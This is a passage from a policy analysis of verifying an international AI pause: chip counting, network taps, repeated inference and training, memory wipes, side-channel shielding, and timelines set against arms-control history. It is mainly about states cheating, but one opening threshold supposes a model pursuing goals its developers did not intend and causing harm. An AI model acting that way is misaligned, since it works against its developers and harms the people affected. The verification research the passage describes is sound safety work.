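- An AI system finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption.
- Somebody uses an AI system to design and make an effective biological weapon with cheap, commercially available equipment.
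- A model that pursues goals its developers didn't intend causes more than a set amount of harm.

These thresholds avoid some of the difficulties of monitoring research. The verifier wouldn't have to decide whether a person or an AI system had thought of an experiment, and better algorithms wouldn't make the thresholds outdated. But a result is visible only after the research that produced it has happened. A company could also keep its best model secret, so tests would work only if the verifier knew about every model and could examine it.

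The speed of improvement is difficult to measure even with good access. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests how soon a sudden acceleration would show up in benchmark scores. In simulations where progress doubled in speed for all models, the method detected the change within two to three months. It also reported an acceleration in an average of 38 per cent of simulations where none had occurred. With that many false alarms, a detection might be enough to prompt questions, but it would be a poor basis for accusing another government of breaking a treaty. Two months would also be far too slow in IFP's most worrying scenario, which involves large jumps in capability every week or even every day.

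IFP's and Scher's approaches could work together. Unexpected results would give inspectors a reason to look at code, experiment logs and the instructions given to AI agents, and those records might show whether a company had broken a rule. Both approaches would still need a rule that inspectors could apply. IFP considers a rule that would allow reinforcement learning only when its purpose was to make a model safer, and warns that this may be impossible to verify even in principle. Negotiators could cap all reinforcement learning to avoid having to judge a developer's intention, which leaves no trace in the chips, but the cap would also restrict safety research.

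## Is the remaining work research or engineering?

Much of the equipment for verifying a pause exists only as a design, a simulation or a small prototype. More money and staff should speed up work on any part that engineers already know how to build, but if nobody knows whether a part can work, governments could spend the money and still have nothing to install.

A part is engineering if a known design meets the requirement and somebody only has to build it, and research if nobody has shown that any design would meet it against a capable state. The answer depends on who is checking whom. A network tap good enough for a company's own auditor may already be on sale, but one that the United States and China use to check each other has to withstand attackers who can tamper with the chips inside it.

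### Progress on 17 workstreams

Amodo Design has graded progress on the 17 workstreams that Plan A's network taps and repeated computation would need. *Fides*, an open-source project that simulates parts of the system in software, lists four as active, six as not started and seven as not on track, with memory wipes as uncertain. Counting memory wipes separately brings the total to 18, so either one of the figures is too high or memory wipes were counted twice. Either way, 12 or 13 of the 17 haven't started or are behind.

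A second account is Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. Lucid is a startup that develops verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the field. Together, the two accounts give grades for 12 workstreams.

| Amodo's grade | Workstreams |
|---|---|
| Active | Algorithms for checking repeated work; ways around small numerical differences in inference |
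| Not started | New types of tap and bandwidth limits; fully reproducible inference software; reproducible network traffic; attacks on the checking system by a test team |
| Not on track | Security of the computers that repeat the work; reporting of results; installation of taps; physical security and audits; devices that look for hidden signals |
| Uncertain | Memory wipes |
| Grade missing from both accounts | Checking algorithms for frontier models; passive optical taps; capturing traffic at the computers that repeat the work; the path from storage to the AI chips; shielding against hidden signals |

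Lucid Computing concludes that the algorithms have made significant progress, but that almost everything else needed for a working system has not. Work can be behind schedule without being difficult. Reporting is behind schedule, for example, but programmers know how to keep a log that nobody can secretly rewrite. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. *Fides* already has a working version. Securing the computers that repeat the work is also behind schedule, and is much harder.

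### Repeating a model's answers

Cankaya deals with rounding errors by reproducing an AI model's answer exactly. Two other methods, TOPLOC and DiFR, allow small differences but are designed to leave a cheat very little room to exploit them.

TOPLOC takes a fingerprint of the calculations inside the model. Unlike an ordinary hash, this fingerprint changes only a little when the calculations change a little, so the verifier can compare its own fingerprint with the prover's and allow a limited difference.

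DiFR checks the words that the model produces, and makes the two sides use the same random numbers to pick them. If the model gives token *i* a probability of *p_i* and the shared random number for that token is *g_i*, the model must pick the token with the highest value of

log *p_i* + *g_i*.

Suppose the model has two candidate tokens, with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.9. The scores are −0.41 and −0.02, so the model has to pick the second token even though the first is more likely. A rounding difference of 0.001 on the verifier's chip would change the result only if the two scores were almost tied, so a cheat would have few chances to hide a message in the choice of words.

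*Fides* found that a cheat couldn't get past this check by matching only the model's most likely token. In the example, that cheat would pick the first token when the verifier expected the second. *Fides* also includes a reconstruction of TOPLOC's algorithm, which withstood both random guessing and a search that improved its guesses step by step. These early tests are useful, but the attacks were run on the project's own copy, which isn't interchangeable with the original software.

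Amodo is building a pilot that is closer to a real system, combining network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Of the main technical parts, repeating inference is probably the closest to ordinary engineering. Developers would still have to adapt it to each company's software and keep it working through frequent updates.

### Repeating part of a training run

Amodo also wants to make it possible to prove that training follows agreed code and data. This would need a large but not impossible amount of storage and computing. Suppose a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP trains a model with a trillion parameters in 100,000 steps. A common setup carries about 14 bytes per parameter from one step to the next, so each saved copy would take up 14 terabytes. Saving a copy after every step would take 1,400 petabytes, or about €25 million of hard drives at the price used earlier for storing a year of inference.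 Repeating one step would take 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about three and a half hours on 1,000 H100s, each running at 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Saving only every hundredth copy would cut the storage to 14 petabytes, but the verifier would then have to repeat 100 steps at a time, which would keep the same 1,000 chips busy for about two weeks. Engineers can trade storage against computing time, but the sealed room would need far more than the three server racks that might be enough for inference.

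Making the repeated step match the original is harder. In each step, thousands of chips calculate updates to the weights and combine them. A smaller group of chips repeating the step would have to combine the updates in the same order to get exactly the same result. If the verifier tolerated differences, somebody would have to work out how much forbidden training could be hidden in them. The check would also have to work on new training methods, which companies keep secret and change often.

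An online comment on Cankaya's system overview calls inference and training "different beasts" and suggests starting with checks on inference. Until checks on training are ready, the parties would rely on testing the finished models. That order makes sense for a pause that allows only inference. It would work much less well for an agreement that permits some training, because tests can miss a model's abilities and nobody can test an undeclared model.

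### Telling training from inference

A verifier might be able to detect training without repeating any of a data centre's work if training left a recognisable pattern in the centre's activity. *Fides* tests this idea on simulated records of what a chip did, how long each operation took and how much data it moved. A simple program uses these records, which contain no text or model weights, to classify the activity as training or inference.

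In one test, a simulated device hides a training step among ordinary inference and declares everything as inference. The device commits to its records, and the verifier then picks a few to examine. With a 46 per cent chance of catching the device in each round, the chance after *n* rounds is

1 − 0.54^*n*,

which reaches 99.8 per cent after ten. In one demonstration, the verifier caught the device in the third round.

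*Fides* also tries a cryptographic method that combines all the recorded operations into one number. The device can then prove that a forbidden operation isn't among them without revealing the rest, and it can't produce the proof if the operation is there. This method caught the same cheat in all 20 trials. Like other such proofs, though, it covers only what is in the record. Whoever set up the system might also be able to forge proofs, so rival governments would have to set it up together.

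None of these tests used data from real chips, and *Fides* describes its classifier as too simple to withstand a serious attack. Most tests on real hardware so far have involved cooperative operators, including the test of the software that identified training with 95 per cent accuracy. To avoid detection, a government could slow its training or break it into pieces unlike any the classifier was trained on. The Compute Verification Project is holding an open competition on this problem, which should help show how easy such evasion is.

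Measuring total power use doesn't require recognising a pattern, but the measurement has to be very accurate. Lucid Computing aims to estimate a chip's computation from its power use with an error of no more than 10 per cent. In a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a consistent error of that size could hide the work of 10,000 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. Lucid plans to combine power data with other evidence, which it would need to do to verify compliance with a limit that low.

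### Wiping the memory

If a verifier could make a data centre erase its memory regularly, a secret training run would keep losing its progress. But it is hard to prove that the data has gone when the party being inspected controls the machines. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how to prove it by filling all the memory with data that the verifier can predict.

1. The verifier sends a short starting number.
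2. The prover's machine uses it to calculate a long series of values, each depending on earlier ones, and stores them until the memory is full.
3. The verifier asks for the values at random places in the memory and sets a very short time limit.
4. A machine that stored the values can read them back in time. A machine that kept something else would have to calculate them again, and the verifier chooses values that take too long to recalculate.

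Amodo Design first ran this on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. It erased more than 1,900 megabytes of the Pi's two gigabytes of memory, along with an attached drive. The company then measured how fast an Nvidia H200 chip and a server processor could do the calculations. A simple version would have needed 61 hours to fill 130 gigabytes, mostly because it had to calculate about 2,000 values for every one it stored. Dividing the memory into smaller pieces made the process much faster. Amodo Design estimates that it would take 43 minutes on one server with newer GB200 chips, not counting disks.

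Disks are the main obstacle to wiping the servers' memory. The drive tested was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gigabytes, and filling one terabyte took more than an hour and a half. Filling the 15 terabytes of disk space in a GB200 system might take over 24 hours. Wiping only the other memory once a day would take up about 3 per cent of the system's working time, so one solution would be to keep the disks outside the monitored servers. That requires redesigning the data centre, which engineers know how to do.

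Security depends on how fast the prover can calculate. Amodo Design assumes a time limit of one millisecond, and the processor it tested could do 40,900 calculations in that time. Recalculating a missing value takes at least 65,536, so a prover with a machine only 1.6 times as fast could cheat. The designers can make the values harder to recalculate. Based on how the method scales, protecting against a machine ten times as fast would take roughly 40 per cent more work. But the verifier would need to know the speed of the fastest machine the prover might have hidden.

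One millisecond is also long enough to fetch data from another machine in the same building, so all the machines would have to be wiped together or cut off from one another. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo Design is still working out how to include them. An undeclared drive would not be wiped at all. Amodo Design reports no attempt by outsiders to defeat the method. It had to correct its first published timings because they left out part of the security requirement.

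### Blocking hidden signals

Side channels are unintended routes around the taps, such as radio waves and sound. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates, from a three-week survey of published research, that a guarded site could limit the leak to a few thousand bits a second. The defences would cost less than 1 per cent as much as the monitored chips.

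The estimate rests on a basic result in information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem. The most information a channel can carry is

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S* ÷ *N*),

where *C* is in bits a second, *B* is the range of frequencies available, *S* is the strength of the signal and *N* is the strength of the noise. A verifier can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters, and add noise with a jammer. To limit a radio channel one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits a second, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Tests suggest that some existing enclosures can weaken radio signals about ten billion times over a wide range of frequencies.

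The formula applies to any such channel, including one an attacker has just invented, but only if the verifier knows how weak the signal is. An attacker might hide a device inside a server where it bypasses the enclosure. MIRI proposes unannounced inspections, X-rays and taking some equipment apart completely. Even then, the survey leaves open whether the inspector or the attacker would have the advantage. Nobody can settle that from published papers, because intelligence agencies don't publish their best methods.

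Cankaya and colleagues' gateway for removing hidden messages from network traffic is at a similar stage. They had modelled it in Python code but not tested it in real-world conditions, according to Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*. The gateway protects only against hidden messages leaving the data centre. It doesn't alter incoming questions, because that could change their meaning, so someone outside could still hide instructions for secret work in ordinary questions.

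The computers in the sealed room may be the hardest part to secure, since they have to run complicated software. Cankaya calls the system overview a working draft and its analysis of possible attacks underdeveloped, and asks security experts what would make these computers safe enough. Using several computers and comparing their results should help, but somebody still has to show that an attacker can't defeat them all.

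### Applying the test

The table rates each part against a rival state with strong hackers and full control of its own data centres. Several ratings are split because making the part work is easier than proving it secure.

| Part | How far testing has gone | Attempts to defeat it | Engineering or research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and sealing declared chips | Inspectors have long used similar methods at nuclear sites | States have had decades to try, at nuclear sites | Engineering, given access |
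| Copying traffic from optical cables | Parts on sale; pilot under way on a rack of H200s | None reported | Engineering |
| Removing hidden messages from traffic | Software simulation | None reported | Research until a physical device withstands attack |
| Repeating inference | Working algorithms; pilot under way on the same rack | *Fides* attacked its own copy | Mostly engineering |
| Repeating training | Designs without a full-scale demonstration | None reported | Research |
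| Telling training from inference | Simulated records; real hardware, mostly with cooperative operators | Simple simulated cheats | Research |
| Wiping memory | Raspberry Pi 5; speeds measured on H200 hardware | None reported | Engineering for known memory, research for hidden memory |
| Securing the computers in the sealed room | Design on paper | None reported | Research |
| Blocking side channels | Literature survey; some commercial products | None reported for the complete design | Engineering for each barrier, research for the whole building |

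No part of the new equipment is publicly known to have withstood a serious attack by a state. Under the strict test, establishing almost any security claim therefore counts as research, even if the equipment is made entirely from ordinary parts.

### The case for calling it engineering

Harack and colleagues find that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Much of the evidence supports this finding. At least six of Amodo's 17 workstreams are purely physical jobs, such as fitting taps, shielding rooms and guarding buildings. When a workstream is listed as "not started", the reason may often be only that nobody has paid for it.

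The taps at the edge of a data centre would also be cheap. Cankaya adds in the research note on network taps that their circuits can be simple enough to inspect physically, because the taps only collect evidence, which other computers analyse. Data centres are moving towards the type of optical fibre that suits the taps best.

Researchers have begun to agree on what to build. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that a group working on the problem had mostly settled on a minimum viable product, which would combine devices fitted to existing data centres with a separate cluster for checking the work. Their agreement on a design suggests that they were not waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

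The strongest point in favour of engineering is that verification doesn't have to be perfect. A bank has to stop every break-in, but a government cheating on a treaty has to avoid detection every time. Cankaya borrows a model from cryptography, the covert adversary, who will cheat only if the likely gain is greater than the likely cost of getting caught. If success is worth *G*, getting caught costs *L* and the chance of detection is *d*, cheating doesn't pay when

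*d* × *L* > (1 − *d*) × *G*.

If the gain from undetected cheating equals the loss from being caught, any chance of detection above 50 per cent is enough to deter it. Several imperfect checks could together reach that level, and guards or inspectors could make up for weak equipment.

The gain from cheating on a pause, however, might be enormous. A government that expected a secret model to give it a decisive military advantage might see the benefit of success as ten times greater than the harm of getting caught. Detection would then have to be more than 91 per cent likely to deter it, or more than 99 per cent if the benefit were a hundred times greater. The parties would also need good evidence that detection was that likely.

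Much of the disagreement over whether the remaining work is research or engineering comes from considering different kinds of agreement. Harack and colleagues consider many kinds, including some much narrower than a pause. Building most of the equipment for a modest agreement is probably an engineering job. A long pause between rivals who each suspect the other of seeking a decisive advantage still depends on research, because somebody has to show that the whole verification system would catch a state determined to cheat.

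### What can money and staff speed up?

More funding would let teams build several designs at once instead of waiting to see whether the first one works. It would also pay for people to attack the designs and for AI servers to test them on. Lucid Computing is starting an 18-month project that does some of this. It will fit its equipment to two servers, each with eight H100s, that a government-funded research institute in Europe is using for its own work. The equipment is meant to show where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded.

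The institute will organise the attacks on Lucid's system. Lucid won't see the test plan in advance, and the two have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. That is a much better test than developers attacking their own work. But Lucid acknowledges that the project won't produce "a treaty-grade verification stack", and that nobody has worked out how to expand the system from two servers to 100,000 chips. The hardest part will be handling so many devices and making sure each one is properly installed.

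Evidence that a system is secure comes from failed attacks, and it accumulates slowly. If 30 independent attacks all failed, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 10 per cent of similar attacks would succeed. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 failures. A larger budget could pay for 300 attacks, but the calculation applies only to attacks like those tested, and a state might have a method that no public team has thought of.

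Cankaya notes that a state could also build a copy of the verification system, practise attacks on it in secret and use only the ones that worked reliably. The verifier might then see no failed attempts. Public testing can remove the weaknesses that ordinary experts would find, but it can't show how many a foreign intelligence service could still find. According to a review that Cankaya quotes, nuclear arms control has "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

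False alarms take time to understand as well. Cables come loose, memory fails and software misjudges unusual cases, and the parties have to learn how often this happens before they can treat a mismatch as suspicious. If a fault occurs once a year at each site, a single pilot might run for years before anyone recognised a pattern. Ten pilots could find it in one year, so funding more of them saves time, provided governments start them before they need the results.

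More funding wouldn't get one government to accept another's tests. If American experts attacked a system for a year and failed, China couldn't be sure whether they had really tried, or had found a weakness and hidden it. China's own experts would have to test the same equipment, and both sides' experts would have a reason to hide any flaw they found, because their government could use it to cheat. Explaining an attack might also reveal a method that an intelligence agency uses elsewhere. Each side would therefore probably do its most important testing in private.

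Joint tests can still help with the rest. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Each side used its own instruments on a real explosion and could judge for itself whether they worked. The United States and China could run a similar test at a small data centre that contained no secrets, well before agreeing on what to pause.

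## When could verification be ready, and is that soon enough?

Published estimates range from a few months to about five years. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "ready". Inspectors could start counting chips soon after two governments let them in, but nobody has built a sealed room that the United States and China would both trust. An estimate also needs a starting date, because a device that takes two years to develop will still be two years away next year if nobody works on it.

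### What do the estimates mean by "ready"?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, November 2024) gives the most detailed estimates, with rough development times for many verification methods.

| Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Register of chips, their owners and locations | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips at declared sites | Under 1 year |
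| Jointly monitored gates and fences | Under 2 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | 1–5 years |
| Location checks using signal delay | 2–4 years |
| Secure processor and enclosure fitted to existing chips | 1–2 years to develop, then about 1 year to make and install |
| The same protection built into new AI chips | 3–5 years |

If a team had started on the processor and enclosure straight away, both would have been in data centres between November 2026 and November 2027. But in April 2026, Ansari still rated this kind of device as needing research, with no finished design. The estimate may still have been right about how long the work takes, because hardly anyone had been doing it.

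Harack and colleagues expected in 2025 that states could verify rules on data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. They compared what states could verify at the time with what they could verify after five years of such effort. Their answer for rules on what data centres compute changed from "no" to "yes", while their answer for a system to detect and respond to AI emergencies only reached "maybe".

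This is a demanding standard for "ready", because Harack and colleagues assumed that a cheater could train a model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover secret military work. An agreement that exempted military data centres might need less time, but it would also leave an obvious place to cheat.

Baker and colleagues don't estimate how many years their technical layers would take. They recommend developing and piloting the equipment first, then having the world's best experts attack it, and then manufacturing it. This order avoids wasting experts' and factories' time on designs that aren't good enough.

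The security record of commercial chips suggests that the attacks could take a while. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken security features made by leading companies. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and secure startup. Repeated attacks can lead to better security. In the early to mid-2010s, people often bypassed the iPhone's startup protections, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones running software that is several years out of date.

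The shortest estimate for a complete monitoring system is one to two years, which Scott Alexander gave for Plan A in Astral Codex Ten in July 2026. The system would then be ready between July 2027 and July 2028. "Ready" here means that the equipment works, even though most data centres don't have it yet and the other government may not have accepted it.

Most of these forecasters have a stake in the subject. Alexander has ties to Plan A and to the groups building its equipment. Scher and Thiergart published their estimates at MIRI, which wants a halt to frontier AI development. Harack's co-authors include Onni Aarne, who helped design the guarantee processor, and Scher. These people know the work better than most, but the short estimates are best read as how long the work would take if it went well.

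### How many people are working on it?

Tom Milton runs Amodo, which is building the inference pilot in Sheffield. In August 2026, he estimated that about 15 engineers worldwide were working full-time on verification (*The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Milton, 2026). He put total spending on research and development for international agreements at less than £15 million, and possibly only £5 million to £10 million. He counted fewer than a dozen projects, at most two of which had more than five full-time staff.

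Milton acknowledges that he is "talking our own book", since Amodo would benefit if governments funded the field. IFP's count is higher, at barely 50 people, but IFP called even that optimistic, and the count may include people who aren't full-time engineers. The field is tiny on either count. Fifteen engineers would be fewer than one for each of the 17 workstreams on Amodo's list.

Grant records provide a partial check on Milton's funding estimate. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for guarantee processors and related devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a wider range of chip-based mechanisms. The total, between £5 million and £11 million at $1.30 to the pound, fits Milton's estimate, although some of the money was for purposes other than verification and other funders may be missing.

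Installing verification equipment in data centres would cost far more than has been spent so far on developing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects the initial hardware for Plan A to cost single-digit billions of dollars, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He also expects the equipment to add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Even $1 billion for the initial hardware would be about 50 times Milton's upper estimate of development spending so far. A government that could afford to install the equipment could easily afford a much larger research programme first.

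Hiring might be harder. The work needs both engineers who understand AI data centres and security experts who have defended systems against other states. Many of the security experts work for intelligence agencies, so a philanthropist can't simply hire them.

Milton wants the British government to bring these skills together at its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. AISI could begin by reviewing existing projects and trying to disguise training as inference in the Sheffield pilot. It would then set up its own team, fund other groups and hold joint experiments with companies and other governments. He suggests holding international experiments in 2027 and wants verification to be a central topic at that year's AI summit in Geneva. The proposals come from a company that would probably take part, and they don't commit the government to anything.

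In the United States, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists verification among seven areas where policymakers should act. They warn that their preferred way of pacing AI will be impossible without preparation now. Bills in Congress would help with part of this. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. A regulator could use those reports to check American companies, but the reports wouldn't give China a way to check those companies.

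In September 2026, the US government announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel lets one country warn the other about an accident, but it doesn't show whether either is keeping a promise. Officials who already meet to discuss incidents could also plan a joint test.

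### How long did arms control take?

In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. In less than two months they agreed on a design with 160 to 170 monitoring stations on land. American tests later that year suggested that underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought.

By 1963 the remaining doubt about verifying a nuclear test ban had become a dispute over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. War on the Rocks points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Better seismographs could reduce the uncertainty, but Khrushchev and Kennedy would still have had to decide how much was tolerable.

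In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they argued for years about how to measure an explosion's size. In December 1987, they agreed to hold the Joint Verification Experiment, which they completed the following September. They signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

| Task | Started | Outcome | Time |
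|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a network to detect nuclear tests | July 1958 | Experts agreed in August 1958 | Less than 2 months |
| Agreeing on inspections for a complete test ban | 1958 | No agreement by 1963 | 5 years |
| Bringing the 150-kiloton limit into force | Signed in 1974 | In force in December 1990 | 16 years |
| Holding the Joint Verification Experiment | Agreed in December 1987 | Both tests measured by September 1988 | 9 months |
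| Inspecting missile sites under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Signed in December 1987 | First inspections in July 1988 | 7 months |
| Confirming that a warhead is real without revealing its design | 1990s or earlier | No treaty uses such a system | About 30 years so far |

Once both governments wanted a deal, inspectors were counting missiles within months. Warhead authentication has taken decades because the equipment has to examine a secret without revealing it. Counting AI chips would be similar to counting missiles. Using the sealed room would be more like authenticating warheads, but its computers would be far more complicated than the warhead equipment.

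The comparison isn't a reliable forecast for AI, though. The 16 years before the test limit came into force included long periods when one government or the other didn't want it in force, so they don't measure how long the technical work took. AI verification can also use commercial cables, cameras and computers, and AI systems may help write and test its software.

Other differences make the task harder. The way rock carries the signal from an explosion barely changes over decades, but companies replace their chips every few years and often change how they train models. A system that took 16 years to approve would arrive several generations too late. Delay also did less harm in nuclear arms control, because both countries kept their arsenals and a late agreement was still useful. War on the Rocks notes that some arms treaties rested on rough equality between the two sides and their ability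 to harm each other. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the two sides might have nothing left to negotiate after a few years.

### A worked timetable

The dates below assume that the United States and China both begin serious work on 1 January 2027. That is optimistic. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at only 5 to 20 per cent. Each month of delay would make every date a month later.

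Crude checks include counting and sealing chips, installing cameras and letting inspectors read company records. They need no new research, so most of the time would be spent negotiating access. A fast negotiation might take six months and a slow one two years, though both figures are assumptions. The first inspections could follow seven months after signature, as they did for missiles in 1988. In the slow case, setting up jointly monitored sites could take the full two years that Scher and Thiergart allow. Together, these steps would take 13 to 48 months, so crude checks would be ready between February 2028 and January 2031.

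Checks that preserve secrecy, such as network taps and a sealed room for repeating work, have to go through six stages. The months in brackets in the table show when each stage would happen if it began halfway through the previous one.

| Stage | Fast | Slow | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 12 months (0–12) | 24 months (0–24) | Sourced, by analogy: Scher and Thiergart's time for developing a device for existing chips |
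| Pilot | 6 months (6–12) | 18 months (12–30) | Fast assumed; slow is the planned length of Lucid Computing's project |
| Adversarial testing | 6 months (9–15) | 24 months (21–45) | Assumed |
| Manufacture | 6 months (12–18) | 12 months (33–45) | Fast is half of Scher and Thiergart's year for production and installation; slow assumed |
| Installation | 6 months (15–21) | 12 months (39–51) | Fast is the other half of that year; slow assumed |
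| Joint acceptance | 9 months (18–27) | 36 months (45–81) | From the decision to hold the 1988 experiment to its second test, or to the treaty's entry into force |

If each stage had to wait for the previous one to finish, the work would take 45 to 126 months and end between October 2030 and July 2037. With the overlaps, it would take 27 to 81 months and end between April 2029 and October 2033.

The fast schedule overlaps the stages, so factories start making the equipment in month 12, while experts keep attacking it until month 15. A serious flaw found in month 14 could mean throwing away two months' production, which is why Baker and colleagues would finish the attacks first. Wasting some network taps would still cost far less than replacing the AI chips, which they calculate at $120 billion for four million H100s at $30,000 each.

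Manufacturing time also depends on how precise the verifier wants the measurements to be. A precise system might need a device for every chip. To make two million devices in six months, factories would have to produce about 11,000 a day. With one device per rack of 72 chips, they would have to produce only about 150 a day, but the measurements would be less precise.

Joint acceptance would save the most time. If American and Chinese experts began testing the equipment together during the pilot, acceptance could run alongside the other work, and installation would finish last. This would shorten the fast schedule from 27 months to 21 and the slow one from 81 months to 51, so the equipment would be ready between October 2028 and April 2031.

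Saving those 30 months in the slow case would take little extra money, but the governments would have to cooperate closely before they had a treaty. Kokotajlo thinks a deal would involve close, continuous cooperation anyway. He compares it to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly even though the Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb project.

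The timetable helps explain why the published estimates differ. In the fast schedule, the equipment passes its tests by April 2028, within Alexander's range, but making, installing and accepting it takes another year. The five years of serious effort that Harack and colleagues use would end in January 2032, between the fast and slow dates.

The slow schedule assumes that the research succeeds, so it isn't a worst case. Checks on inference could plausibly follow this timetable, but checks on training still depend on unsolved research and might take longer than 81 months or never become good enough.

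### Would verification arrive before automated AI research?

Many proposals for a pause or slowdown aim to have rules in place before AI systems can do most AI research. Forecasts of that date vary widely, partly because they cover different milestones.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026), though companies often miss their targets. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo sees about an even chance that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

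The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, gives a much later date in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. But the institute's definition requires AI to be better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could automate AI research without being an excellent lawyer or accountant, so a pause could be needed well before 2050. The institute has said that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

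The table compares these dates with the overlapping schedule, in which joint acceptance comes last.

| Forecast | Crude checks, fast (February 2028) | Crude checks, slow (January 2031) | Secrecy-preserving checks, fast (April 2029) | Secrecy-preserving checks, slow (October 2033) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target, March 2028 | 1 month early | 34 months late | 13 months late | 67 months late |
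| Kokotajlo's median, December 2028 | 10 months early | 25 months late | 4 months late | 58 months late |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert median, 2050 | About 22 years early | About 19 years early | About 21 years early | About 16 years early |

If either early forecast is right, only the crude checks would be ready in time, and only on the fast schedule. Starting joint tests during the pilot would make the secrecy-preserving checks ready by October 2028 on the fast schedule, two months before Kokotajlo's median forecast. If the late forecast is right, or any other forecast after October 2033, all the checks in the table would be ready in time, even on the slow schedule.

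A one-month margin is too small to rely on. To get even that margin, two governments that haven't agreed on what to pause would have to negotiate inspections in the first half of 2027. If inspectors arrived before March 2028, they could freeze the large runs or seal some of the chips, but AI systems could still do research on the chips still in use.

### Could crude checks hold until better ones were ready?

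If governments stopped large training runs in February 2028, automated research would probably arrive later than it would have otherwise. Better verification equipment could then be useful even if it arrived after the date originally forecast for automated research, provided the pause lasted long enough.

Gan's model offers a way to estimate how long that might be. In it, a country that falls behind catches up through its own research and by learning from the leader. As it gets closer, it has less to learn from the leader, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its initial lead suggests. But the growing supply of computing power lets a secret project reach the frontier sooner. Cooperation remains worthwhile only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than it gains from the agreement.

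In Gan's worked example, the pause can hold until month 18.9. If both countries do the same amount of safety research and can verify it, the pause can hold until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

On the fast schedules, crude checks would begin 14 months before the secrecy-preserving ones were ready, and even the shortest pause in Gan's example would last that long. If the secrecy-preserving checks followed the slow schedule, the gap would be 68 months, more than twice as long as the pause could last in the best case. Joint testing from the pilot onwards would cut the gap to 38 months, which is still longer than the best-case pause.

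These numbers come from one illustrative example, so a real pause might last longer or collapse sooner. They are still some evidence that governments shouldn't start a crudely verified pause and then take several years to develop better verification. Every visit by inspectors may reveal secrets, and as those losses add up, both countries will have more reason to leave the pause. If officials count lost secrets as part of the burden of monitoring, equipment that protects secrets is one way to reduce that burden, which prolongs the pause in Gan's example.

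### What becomes harder to check in the meantime?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of an agreement to fail. Monitoring known sites and tracking new chips would remain possible, but monitoring would get more expensive as more people gained the means to cheat.

The effect could be large within the timetable. Suppose a secret project has a year to match a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train in January 2027, and its chips run at 40 per cent utilisation. The table shows how many H100-equivalents the project would need if the computing power required to match the model fell by a factor of three each year, one of the lower published estimates. The last column uses a factor of 1.9, which Forethought's figures imply for small training runs that don't grow.

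| Start of the secret run | Chips needed at 3 times a year | Chips needed at 1.9 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 39,600 | 39,600 |
| April 2029 | 3,300 | 9,300 |
| October 2033 | 24 | 520 |

In January 2027, satellites would have a reasonable chance of finding this project if it used a single site. By April 2029, the project could be too small for satellites to find at either rate. By October 2033, its chips might fit in a small office at the faster rate, or draw about as much power as six of the 100-kilowatt containers mentioned earlier at the slower rate.

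Equipment that is ready in 2033 could therefore work perfectly at declared sites and still miss serious violations elsewhere. The project in the table would reproduce a 2027 model, so it would be dangerous only if that model is. Even so, governments can't wait for the sealed room before they start the inventory of chips. They could begin years earlier with existing methods, while the chips are easier to find.

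### What can start before there is a deal?

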